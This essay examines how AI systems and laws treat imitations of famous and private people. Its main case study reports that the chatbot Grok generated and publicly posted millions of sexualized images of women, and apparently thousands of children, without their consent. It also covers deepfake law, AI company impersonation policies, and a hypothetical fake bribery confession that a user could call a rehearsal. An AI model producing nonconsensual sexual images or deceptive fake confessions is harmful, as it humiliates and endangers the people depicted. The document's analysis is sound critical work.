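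The other problem is that Washington's law is written to protect everyone, wherever they live or lived. In 2014 a federal appeals court let Washington apply its law to the rights of the guitarist Jimi Hendrix, who was a legal resident of New York when he died. New York did not recognize such rights after death at the time. But the judges relied on the dispute's connections to Washington and limited their ruling to its facts. A stronger constitutional challenge might come from a Florida company that used a dead Floridian in an online advertisement that a few people in Washington saw.

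The law may also be expensive for a private person to use. People who appear in the same unauthorized use cannot bring a class action under it like the one Julia Angwin filed on behalf of everyone in Grammarly's Expert Review. The winner can recover legal fees, which might persuade a lawyer to take a small case, but a private person who loses may have to pay the other side's fees.

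## Sexual images of the famous and the unknown: Grok in early 2026

Washington's right of publicity law would have done little for the women whom the chatbot Grok undressed in images around the turn of 2026, because most users who requested the pictures were not advertising anything. Grok's developer, xAI, was then the company through which Elon Musk owned X, where Grok has a public account. Users could reply to anyone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posted the result publicly.

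### How many pictures Grok posted

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

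Conger and her colleagues at the *New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualized pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, included men and children in its count and estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

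The center counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total includes some fairly mild ones. Both estimates are also based on what the pictures show, which doesn't reveal whether the people in them agreed. Some users presumably asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk seems to have done. But even if the women had agreed to half the pictures in the smaller estimate, Grok would have posted about 100,000 sexualized pictures of women a day without their agreement.

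The center's sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the estimate rests on so few images, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image would meet the legal definition.

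### Who was in them

Most of the people in the pictures were probably not famous. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1 and used Google's Gemini model to describe them. Gemini identified a public figure in only 6%. It also classified 2% as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

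The 6% covers every kind of image. The public figures Grok depicted most often were Donald Trump, Musk and four male soccer stars, while about four-fifths of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Famous people may therefore have made up an even smaller share of the sexualized pictures. But Gemini would have missed many semi-public people, such as influencers with a small following.

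Conger and colleagues found that the women included popular influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as people who seemed to be everyday users. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good in an image, after an immigration agent had killed her in Minneapolis on January 7. Millions of people knew her name by then only because of how she had died.

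In some cases Bouchaud examined, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and men had replied asking Grok to alter it. Drew Crecente learned about the chatbot of his daughter only through a Google alert, but many of these women could see the fakes appear under their own posts. They still had no control over the images. "I didn’t give you my permission," one of them wrote to Grok on January 5, telling it to delete a picture of her.

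Other research also suggests that private people have become common targets. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days early in 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes. They classified 55.8% as showing non-celebrities, even though they counted any influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity. Earlier studies had put the figure at 4.7%.

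That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because MrDeepFakes, a leading site in the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets, while 4chan has no such rule. There is still good reason to expect some change. Making a sexual fake used to take skill and many pictures of the target, so film stars were the easiest people to fake. Now one photograph can be enough, and nearly everyone has one online.

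### xAI's restrictions and the investigations

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in the first days of January, Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards." On January 8, X limited Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism noted that paying users could still make images that undressed strangers.

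On January 14, X stopped all users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could make sexual images in private.

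X's new rule covered "real people," famous or not, and X said it had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting such pictures. xAI was apparently failing to protect even famous people, whose faces are the easiest for a filter to recognize.

According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. People suing over the images accuse xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails" and of training Grok on images of child sexual abuse.

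Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). In October, Ofcom warned X that it still had serious concerns about illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

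The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26, which was still open in early December. European law requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." A European ban on AI tools that undress people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much unless regulators enforce the existing ones.

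### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American law on these images is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone online without their consent, including AI-made fakes. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors have to show that:

- the person depicted did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
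- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is a minor, the law has no exception for matters of public concern and applies if the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse anyone sexually.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no separate category for public figures, so an actress does not have to prove more than a barista would, and neither has to show actual malice. The exception for matters of public concern could still affect famous people more, because someone who publishes a fake of a senator is more likely to invoke it. The law doesn't define "public concern", but the claim would probably be weak under the *Snyder v. Phelps* test, since a fake nude of a senator gives no information about how she votes.

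Satire is a harder case. In July 2025 the comedy *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic fake video of Donald Trump walking naked through a desert. Even viewers who disliked the joke could see that it was about a president. The exception for satire seems designed to protect work like this, and it would rarely help someone who made a nude picture of a former partner.

The law also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted (Stephan, 2025, *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*). This requirement has no exception for matters of public concern, so a politician could use it to demand the removal of a satirical nude that would be legal to publish. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself.

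The 48-hour rule did not yet bind X when Grok was posting its millions of pictures, because platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process. Many of those pictures would have fallen outside the law anyway, because it covers only nudity and sexual acts, and a fake of a woman in a bikini usually shows neither. A fake also has to be indistinguishable from a genuine image, so the law excludes obvious fakes, however humiliating they are. It is unclear who "knowingly" published a picture that Grok posted automatically at a user's request.

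Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, criticizes laws like this because they do nothing until someone has made an image and someone else has found it. This hurts private people most, since they are the least likely to hear about a fake in time.

Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue people who make or share sexual fakes. The Senate passed it, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

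### Women in politics

Famous women can sometimes get help that other people can't. Stephan notes that in January 2024, sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew 27 million views on X in 19 hours. X temporarily blocked searches for her name. It would be unlikely to do that for a school caretaker, though fakes of a caretaker would also rarely be viewed so widely.

Power and some fame don't seem to protect women in legislatures from this kind of abuse. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, searched 11 deepfake sites for the names and nicknames of everyone in Congress. Its *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports 35,239 mentions of 26 members. The 19th (2024) reported that 25 of them were women and one was a man. That was nearly one in six congresswomen, compared with one in 386 congressmen. Younger members were more likely to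 be on the sites, but party made no difference.

Most of the images disappeared soon after the researchers warned the members' offices, though the researchers could not explain why. They called the quick response a "disparity of privilege" because a woman without a congressional office would be unlikely to get one.

Shultz's newer and larger count covered 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. He found 138 women and nine men who were depicted on deepfake pornography sites or otherwise associated with them, about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After he adjusted for age, political leaning, prominence in parliament and other factors, women were still 33 times more likely to be affected. More prominent members were also at greater risk.

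The researchers found fake sexual images or videos in only 38 of the 147 politicians' cases, according to Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*. Many of the other politicians appeared on pages that combined a biography and ordinary photographs with links to apps that digitally undress people.

Mixnews' *Даже депутатский статус не защитил* (2026) reported that a related check of the European Parliament found 46 women and four men on such sites, but sexual fakes of only eight members, all women. Some of the other results were leftover search entries for pages that might never have contained a fake.

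Shultz also found that legislators in countries with specific deepfake laws were no safer. He blames weak enforcement. But countries with a bigger problem may have passed laws sooner, which a single count cannot rule out.

Justice Powell's reasons for protecting public figures less do not apply well here. A congresswoman can announce that a video is fake, but people can still watch it, and the announcement may lead more of them to look for it. By seeking office she invited scrutiny of her record, and perhaps of her private life, but a fake video gives people nothing real to examine.

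A politician also can't easily keep photos of herself from people who make fakes, because her official portrait is enough and she can't campaign without being photographed. *'Virtual rape'* (Davies, 2026) describes a UN Women survey of more than 640 women in public-facing roles, such as journalists and activists, in 119 countries. Only 6% reported deepfakes or other manipulated images of themselves, but more than 40% said they had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse. The survey covered online abuse in general, so it does not show how much of this self-censorship deepfakes caused.

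Nina Jankowicz, a semi-public person who runs the American Sunlight Project, learned from a Google alert in 2023 that someone had put her in deepfake pornography. She told The 19th that a copyright claim against the original poster had not stopped the videos from spreading.

### Do people mind less when the victim is famous?

*Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements* (Fido, Rao and Harper, 2022) reports two British studies, the first experiments on whether a victim's fame changes how people judge pornographic fakes. In the first study, 290 adults read about someone who made a pornographic fake of a person they were attracted to and shared it with friends. The victim was either a barista or a celebrity known for acting and singing. Participants then rated the case on seven-point scales.

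Participants thought the celebrity would suffer less harm than the barista, by about half a point. The difference came almost entirely from the men, who rated the harm to a celebrity 0.8 points lower. Men also considered the fake less criminal when it showed a celebrity. Women's ratings barely changed between the two. Overall, participants did not blame celebrities more than baristas.

In the second study, 364 people each read six stories in which the victim was a celebrity, a friend or a stranger, and the maker either kept the fake or shared it. They rated the harm about one point higher for a friend or a stranger than for a celebrity. Their ratings of how criminal the act was differed less, by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

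The stories differed in more than fame. The maker had known the friend for nearly ten years, and the two had once kissed, so participants may have been reacting to a betrayal. But the gap was almost as large for the stranger, who had never met the maker.

The later paper *Judgement Differences of Types of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse* (2024) reports an experiment in which the victim's fame made no difference to how 207 people judged cases of real intimate images, domestic abuse or sexual abuse. The researchers suggested that the public may have become more sympathetic to victims. But they did not test deepfakes, and 79% of their participants were women, whose ratings had not depended on fame in the first British study. Only about 35 people read each story, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. A larger experiment by Eaton and colleagues (2025), with 1,925 adults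 in three countries, did test deepfakes but varied the victim's race and gender rather than fame.

In *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes*, Marns and Hollett (2026) asked 213 heterosexual men in Australia how likely they would be to make a pornographic deepfake in various situations. The men were more willing when the target was a celebrity than someone they knew. Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation* suggests that social distance makes the harm seem smaller.

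This attitude is a poor guide to what an AI owes a celebrity, because the participants were guessing how a famous person would feel and may have been wrong. Twomey, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *What do you expect?*, analyzed public statements by celebrities who had been through this and found that they, too, struggled to get anything done about it. In the second British study, people with more manipulative personalities also saw less harm, but their opinion is not a reason to relax the rules.

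Popular attitudes can affect how much harm a sexual deepfake does. If viewers assume that every sexual video of a film star is fake, such a video will damage her reputation less than a similar one would damage a barista's. That might justify awarding her less compensation for lost reputation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to make the video, just as a rich person's ability to replace a bicycle doesn't give anyone permission to steal it. And if the police and platforms assume that celebrities don't mind, they will do less to help them.

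### The pervert's dilemma and virtual domination

Suppose a man makes a fake sexual video of an actress, watches it alone and deletes it, and she never finds out. Most people would still say he did something wrong, but it is hard to explain why.

*Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), by the philosopher Carl Öhman, describes a puzzle about private deepfakes. Most people accept that someone may privately fantasize about another person without asking. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of an actress and keeps it to himself seems to do something similar, since he also creates a sexual image from what he has seen of her. If there is no relevant difference, we must either condemn the fantasy or excuse the deepfake.

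Öhman argues that the moral difference between deepfake pornography and private fantasy appears only when we consider the practice as a whole. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly depicts women and helps to sustain their unequal position in society, a role that private fantasies do not share. Each deepfake is wrong partly because it belongs to this wider practice.

This argument applies to famous women as well as unknown ones. A fake of a famous woman may do more damage of the kind Öhman describes, because more people see it. Jankowicz said that sexual fakes of politicians send a message to "women everywhere" about what may happen if they speak up. But the argument explains what is wrong with the practice better than it explains what the man owes this actress. It also doesn't easily explain why a fake of a man would be wrong, though most people would consider it wrong too.

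In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), Regina Rini and Leah Cohen focus more on the person depicted. They describe a wrong they call "virtual domination." The maker of a sexual deepfake makes someone's likeness do whatever he wants without her consent, and the likeness cannot refuse. On this view, he wrongs her even if nobody believes the video. Consent features like the one in Sora address this wrong directly, while a label does not.

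Someone might object that a person who writes an erotic story about a real actress also decides what she does in it, yet many people would find the story distasteful without calling it domination. A defender of the argument could reply that the story only describes her, whereas the deepfake uses her own face and body to show her doing it. This reply is plausible, but it makes the wrong depend on realism, so a crude fake might be less wrong than a convincing one.

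Virtual domination does not depend on prominence either. A film star's career is little evidence that she has given up control over sexual images of herself. Although she lets photographers and directors shape how she looks on screen, actors often negotiate sex scenes in detail, including what the camera may show.

Prominence may matter more for another harm that Rini and Cohen discuss. A public deepfake can force its target to talk about something she would rather ignore, if only to deny it. Reporters are likely to ask a prime minister about a fake video, while a barista may instead have to explain it to her employer, without a press office to help her.

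The relationship between the maker and the target can make the domination worse. A former partner who controlled what a woman wore or whom she met can use a deepfake to keep controlling her. Strangers on X had no such history with most of the women they asked Grok to undress. But by having Grok post the pictures under a woman's own photographs, they showed her that her refusal did not matter, however many followers she had.

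## What AI companies' written rules say about the four groups

As written, X's ban on undressing "real people" protects a film star and a schoolgirl equally. The companies behind the main text chatbots also rarely distinguish people by fame in their written rules. They mostly forbid imitations that would mislead or hurt someone. When they single people out, it is usually because those people hold or seek public office.

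Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a usage policy for customers, who can lose their accounts if they break it. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, describe how the companies want their models to behave. A chatbot can follow its instructions and still contribute to a usage policy violation, because a user may ask for an innocent-looking text and then post it as genuine.

### Anthropic's rules

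Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating "real individuals or entities" to mislead an audience about who wrote something, but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction." The rule applies equally to public and private people.

The exemption is narrower than the protection American defamation law gives satire. The Texas newspaper in *New Times v. Isaacks* won because a reasonable reader would have recognized its article as satire, and the court did not require a label. A user who posts an absurd, unlabeled confession might win a lawsuit for the same reason and still break Anthropic's policy, unless Anthropic counts obvious absurdity as disclosure.

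Anthropic separately bans content that falsely appears to come from "a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign, or news outlet," including fabricated statements and endorsements. This rule depends on a person's role, so it covers an obscure county clerk, who is an official, but not a film star. It partly covers a local journalist, since a fake article under her newspaper's name would break the rule but a fake post from her personal account might not. The same part of the policy bans mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. That ban would cover calls like Steve Kramer's, no matter whose voice they used.

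The policy also forbids using Claude to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals, and this rule has no exception for satire. Taken literally, it would rule out much political comedy, since cartoonists often want to humiliate the politicians they draw. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend that, so Claude has to judge when ridicule becomes harassment.

Claude's constitution encourages that kind of judgment, which Anthropic generally prefers to strict rules, and warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It also lets businesses give Claude a persona, though Claude should give them less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. A comedy app might therefore have Claude speak as a prime minister. Anthropic's usage policy would require the app to tell its users that they were talking to an AI, but would not require it to say whether the prime minister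 had agreed.

An actor who objects to being imitated cannot give Claude orders. When a user shares a document that contains instructions, Anthropic wants Claude to treat them as information, not commands. If a user pasted in the actor's open letter telling AI companies to leave him alone, Claude would not have to obey it, but could weigh his objection against the user's reasons.

### OpenAI's rules

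OpenAI bans "impersonation" in the same line as fraud and spam, and separately bans harassment and defamation. Its usage policies have no special category for public figures and no stated exception for parody. A sketch labeled as parody is probably allowed anyway, because OpenAI lists impersonation among the ways of manipulating, deceiving or exploiting people. Anthropic's wording would still reassure a cautious satirist more.

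OpenAI also forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." The rule applies only when someone might mistake the imitation for the real thing, so a clearly labeled imitation doesn't need consent. OpenAI gives photorealistic images and voices as examples of a likeness, and it is unclear whether a writing style would count.

OpenAI's election rules are stricter than Anthropic's in one way. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits anyone from using its services to produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate. An opposition party that used ChatGPT to fill its ads with joke confessions by the prime minister would break this rule even if it labeled each one as parody. OpenAI also bans fake endorsements and deceptive synthetic media. In 2024, it listed "chatbots impersonating candidates" among the abuses it wanted to prevent.

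The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treated public figures differently when someone asked for personal information about them. In its example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, and ChatGPT should give the office number but refuse to give her personal one. That reasoning doesn't apply to imitation, because the office number is already public and useful to residents, whereas a confession invented in an imitation of the mayor isn't information about her.

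Other parts of the 2025 version address imitation more directly, and they apply regardless of fame. A model that can speak should use only its preset voices, so ChatGPT could read out a prime minister's speech but should not copy his voice. If a user asks how to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, ChatGPT should refuse and offer help with the claim instead. A fake signed confession would raise a similar problem, because it would also be false evidence that someone had approved the words.

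The 2025 version was more permissive about insults. Under it, ChatGPT should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless a user explicitly asks for it and no other principle forbids it. OpenAI's example is a short, balding professor who asks for jokes about himself. He has agreed to the jokes, but no one can assume the same of a colleague the user wants to mock.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the August version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This could matter for a fake confession, since a user who requests one may be assuming that the person did something wrong. On October 29, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists no rule on imitating people among the changes.

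*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the two texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. One difference is that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on private personal information when it explains the purpose of its most binding rules. That might help someone whose old messages a user has uploaded, though it does more to protect their private information than to prevent imitation of how they write. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI has made famous people easier to imitate than unknown ones.

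### Character.AI, Meta and xAI

Character.AI bans impersonating anyone, famous or not. It also has a broader ban on using someone's persona without permission. The only exception to that ban is vague, so the ban might cover a labeled sketch that Anthropic's policy clearly allows.

Meta's promises about Muse Image and X's restrictions on Grok concerned pictures, so they don't settle whether Meta's chatbot or Grok may write a false confession in someone's name.

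### A confession to taking bribes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "write a first-person statement admitting to taking bribes" in the name of a prime minister, a film actor, a local newspaper reporter or a school caretaker. There is no evidence that any of them took a bribe. The user might want the statement for a labeled comedy sketch, an unlabeled social media post or a private rehearsal.

The table shows which feature would decide each case under Anthropic's and OpenAI's written rules.

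| Person imitated | Labeled sketch | Unlabeled post | Private rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Label: probably allowed | Deception: forbidden. Identity adds a second ban at Anthropic | No deception: probably allowed |
| Actor | Label: probably allowed | Deception: forbidden | No deception: probably allowed |
| Local reporter | Label, unless the bribe sounds like a real accusation | Deception: forbidden. Identity may add a second ban at Anthropic | Harm: allowed unless the user treats it as evidence |
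| Caretaker | Harm: depends on whether it teases or humiliates him | Deception: forbidden | Harm: allowed unless it helps the user harass him |

The sketch about the prime minister is the easiest to allow. Anthropic exempts disclosed parody, and OpenAI's rules don't seem to forbid a joke that nobody would mistake for a confession. The same applies to the sketch about the actor. The public has less need to ridicule an actor than a prime minister, but neither company requires jokes to have a democratic purpose.

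A label protects the reporter less. If the sketch has her taking money from the developer of a new stadium, readers will understand that she didn't write it, but some may suspect that its author knows of real payments. Anthropic's ban on misleading information about a person and OpenAI's ban on defamation could then apply. The user could remove most of the risk by making the payment too absurd to believe, for example by having the team's mascot pay her in hot dogs.

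Whether the policies allow the caretaker's sketch depends on the user's intent. His colleagues might enjoy hearing him "admit" at his retirement party that he unlocked the gym in return for cookies. But if a student circulates the same text around the school to make him miserable, it is harassment under both policies, even with the label.

Both companies forbid the unlabeled post for all four people because readers would take it for a real confession. Anthropic has another reason to forbid it for the prime minister, since he is an official. The reporter may get the same extra protection if the post seems to come from her newspaper. Only the general rules cover the actor and the caretaker, but they are enough to forbid the post.

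A private rehearsal deceives nobody. An interviewer might practice follow-up questions in case the prime minister confesses on air, the actor's publicist might practice handling a scandal, and the reporter's editor, who suspects her of taking payments, might practice confronting her. The danger is that the editor comes to treat the AI's invented confession as evidence, as could happen with the user rehearsing a talk with a former partner.

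The confession could also be real. A prime minister who has decided to resign over bribes may ask a speechwriter to draft the announcement, and OpenAI allows its tools to help with speeches that a person will deliver. The speechwriter's request might match a forger's word for word. It is legitimate because the prime minister has given permission, which the chatbot usually cannot check.

### When the user doesn't give a reason

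Many users would ask for the confession without explaining what it is for. Under the 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT should assume good intentions when a request is unclear. OpenAI also told it never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A forger would probably lie if asked, but a careless user might admit to planning a prank post. By not asking, ChatGPT would miss the chance to suggest a label.

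According to thezvi, the October 2026 version encourages models to seek clarification or offer safer alternatives when needed. This seems to be about understanding what people want, so it may not change the rule against questioning their motives. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but also to treat users as relatively trusted adults.

OpenAI accepts that a model cannot prevent every misuse. It explained in 2025 that some violations depend on what people do with a text afterward, and that it deals with these mainly outside the model. Measures such as account monitoring may catch someone who produces hundreds of fake statements, but they are much less likely to catch a user who asks for one fake confession and posts it in a neighborhood group, because OpenAI would see the request but not the post.

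The two companies also disagree about how much a model should decide for itself. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Joanne Jang made a similar argument about image generation when she said OpenAI did not want to judge who is "important enough."

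Anthropic gives Claude more discretion but concedes that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. A user who wants a fake post can call it a rehearsal, and a model that relies on the stated purpose may write it. A flat ban on confessions in real people's names would close that loophole but would also block a lot of satire.

Detailed examples might help, but thezvi complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A better example would be a user who asks for an absurd confession by a prime minister, with no label saying it's fake, because that user could be a comedian or a forger.

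A chatbot can avoid some of these problems by checking whether the user's request requires imitating a real person. A drama student who wants to practice a confession can use an invented caretaker. A satirist usually needs the actual prime minister, so the chatbot could write the sketch and include the disclosure in the text, where the user would have to delete it on purpose.

### Do models follow the rules?

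*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's new tests for how closely models follow the Model Spec. The Model Spec covers many kinds of behavior, from honesty to style, so a model's overall score would not show how well it handles imitation or whether it treats famous people differently. In October, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect that month's update, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

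Researchers could test the effect of fame by adapting a method from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one of its fairness examples, a user submits the same mathematical proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and the model should give both the same score. Researchers could send the bribery request many times, changing only whose confession it is, and compare how often the model refuses, adds a label or asks a question.

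The testers would have to choose the names carefully. If the politicians in the test had faced bribery charges and the actors had not, those charges, rather than fame, might explain a difference in refusals. Private individuals are harder to include because using their real names would mean generating false confessions about them. Invented names would avoid that, but a model might treat an unfamiliar name as fictional and write more freely than it would about a real person.

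Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 user conversations from one week. About 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election integrity policies, which would be five conversations. That is too few to show how people tend to abuse Claude before an election. The figure also leaves out false confessions by actors and caretakers, because they have nothing to do with elections, and it would probably miss a forger who claimed to be rehearsing.

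### How a model can misjudge fame

A model can apply a rule about famous people only if it can identify who is famous. Without a web search, it has to rely on what the user tells it and on how the name appeared in its training data, and both can be misleading.

Training data ends at a certain date, and people's positions change afterward. An older model's data might include Spencer Pratt's reality television career but not his candidacy for mayor of Los Angeles, so the model could fail to apply Anthropic's election rule to him once it covered him. The data can also make people seem famous after the public has forgotten them, as may happen to a child from a viral clip who has since grown up.

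A school caretaker called Chris Evans would have the same name as an American film actor and a British broadcaster. If a user asked a chatbot for a funny confession by "Chris Evans," it might respond as if the user meant the actor. The user could then send the confession to parents at the school, who would think of the caretaker. A similar mix-up may explain the false biography on Jennifer Crecente's chatbot.

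Fame is often confined to one country or language. Zhang Xuefeng was well known to Chinese families choosing universities, but mostly English training data might contain little about him. The prime minister of Tuvalu may appear in less English text than a minor American podcaster. A model that measured importance by the amount of text would then rank the podcaster above the prime minister, although it could correct the mistake if it recognized the office.

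Web search helps most when a chatbot's knowledge is outdated. It is less reliable for shared names, because the results may mix several people. Finding nothing doesn't prove that someone is private, since the person may be famous in another language or hold a local office that nobody writes about. If a chatbot were more willing to imitate celebrities, users would have a reason to exaggerate the fame of the person they want imitated.

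These mistakes matter more on JanitorAI, which allows characters based on celebrities but not on private individuals, than they do when a company forbids deceptive imitation of anyone. If a user created a character named Chris Evans, JanitorAI's moderators would have to work out whether the user meant a celebrity or a private individual with the same name.

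## Should duties follow prominence or vulnerability?

A chatbot that mistakes a school caretaker for a film actor makes a serious moral error only if it owes the two men different things. Laws and company rules differ on whether it does. An AI might owe people less as they become more famous, or more if an imitation could easily hurt them. It might owe everyone the same, or its duties might depend mainly on whether the person holds power over others.

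### Can famous people answer a fake?

The idea that duties fall as prominence rises extends the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Gertz* from defamation to imitation. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. Famous people can answer a false or unwelcome portrayal more easily than unknown people can.
2. Famous people accepted exposure when they entered public life.
3. An AI owes less protection to people who can answer back and have accepted the risk.

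Famous people have better access to an audience when they deny something, but changing what that audience thinks seems to be hard. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with fake videos of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician. The fake Pelosi sympathized with the rioters who broke into the Capitol, and the fake Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Both videos contradicted what the politicians were known for, yet they hurt the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized the videos were fake.

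Other evidence is less worrying. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, deepfakes had a modest effect on political attitudes overall, and none for one of the two invented stories. They had a clearer effect on memory. Of the participants who read a fake story as text, 6% falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a better deepfake from a paid service. Someone who denies the event may therefore be contradicting what people think they remember.

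Famous people also have more fakes to deny. Answering every one would take up most of a film star's time. Honest denials may also become less convincing as deepfakes spread, because guilty people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) discusses this problem, which legal scholars call the "liar's dividend."

Even a completely successful denial only corrects a false belief, which is no help to someone who objects to the imitation itself.

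### Does seeking fame mean accepting simulation?

A woman who runs for office can expect opponents to quote her, criticize her and make fun of her. They are responding to things she has said or done. A deepfake shows her doing something she never did, and it is much less obvious that she has accepted this.

Candidates are owed no less because they knew about deepfakes when they chose to run. A shopkeeper who opens a store in an area with many burglaries also knows the risk, and burglars don't owe her any less because of it. Candidates do have to accept scrutiny, because voters need it to judge them, but voters don't need realistic videos of things the candidates never did.

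Even explicit consent may cover little of what an AI does with a person's data. In *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people can consent to the use of their data in training an AI, but cannot meaningfully consent to everything the AI might later produce from it. If signing a consent form doesn't authorize those outputs, becoming a successful actor doesn't either.

Public interviews raise the same problem. *InterviewSim* (2026) describes a system that used interviews to simulate 1,000 personalities. The researchers acknowledge that combining the interviews for this purpose creates "privacy and reputational risks beyond ordinary viewing," and that the people simulated get no direct benefit. Those people had agreed to answer an interviewer's questions, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let software answer new ones for them.

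Comedians imitated politicians long before AI existed, so a candidate can reasonably expect impressions. That expectation supports allowing imitations that everyone recognizes as commentary, but not a general rule that an AI owes famous people less.

### Goodin and the duty to protect vulnerable people

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin begins with duties that most people accept, such as those to family, friends and clients. He argues that these duties arise because other people's interests depend on what we do. A common explanation is that we took them on voluntarily, but Goodin points out that we never chose many of them. If he is right, we also have duties to strangers whose interests depend on us, even though we have promised them nothing.

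Goodin's view fits people whom an AI imitates, who usually have no agreement with the company behind it. He holds that what the AI owes them depends on how much its choices could affect their interests, whether or not there is an agreement.

*The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on Goodin's book, quotes his claim that people are vulnerable "to particular agents with respect to particular sorts of threats." On this view, vulnerability is not a fixed trait. A film star might suffer little from a rumor about an unpaid loan but be as vulnerable as anyone to a sexual deepfake.

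The AI's responsibility also depends on what its refusal would prevent. A user who wants a false written confession can type one without help, so a refusal protects the victim only a little. But few users could copy the victim's voice without software. By Goodin's reasoning, a voice generator therefore has more responsibility for a fake recording than a chatbot has for a similar text.

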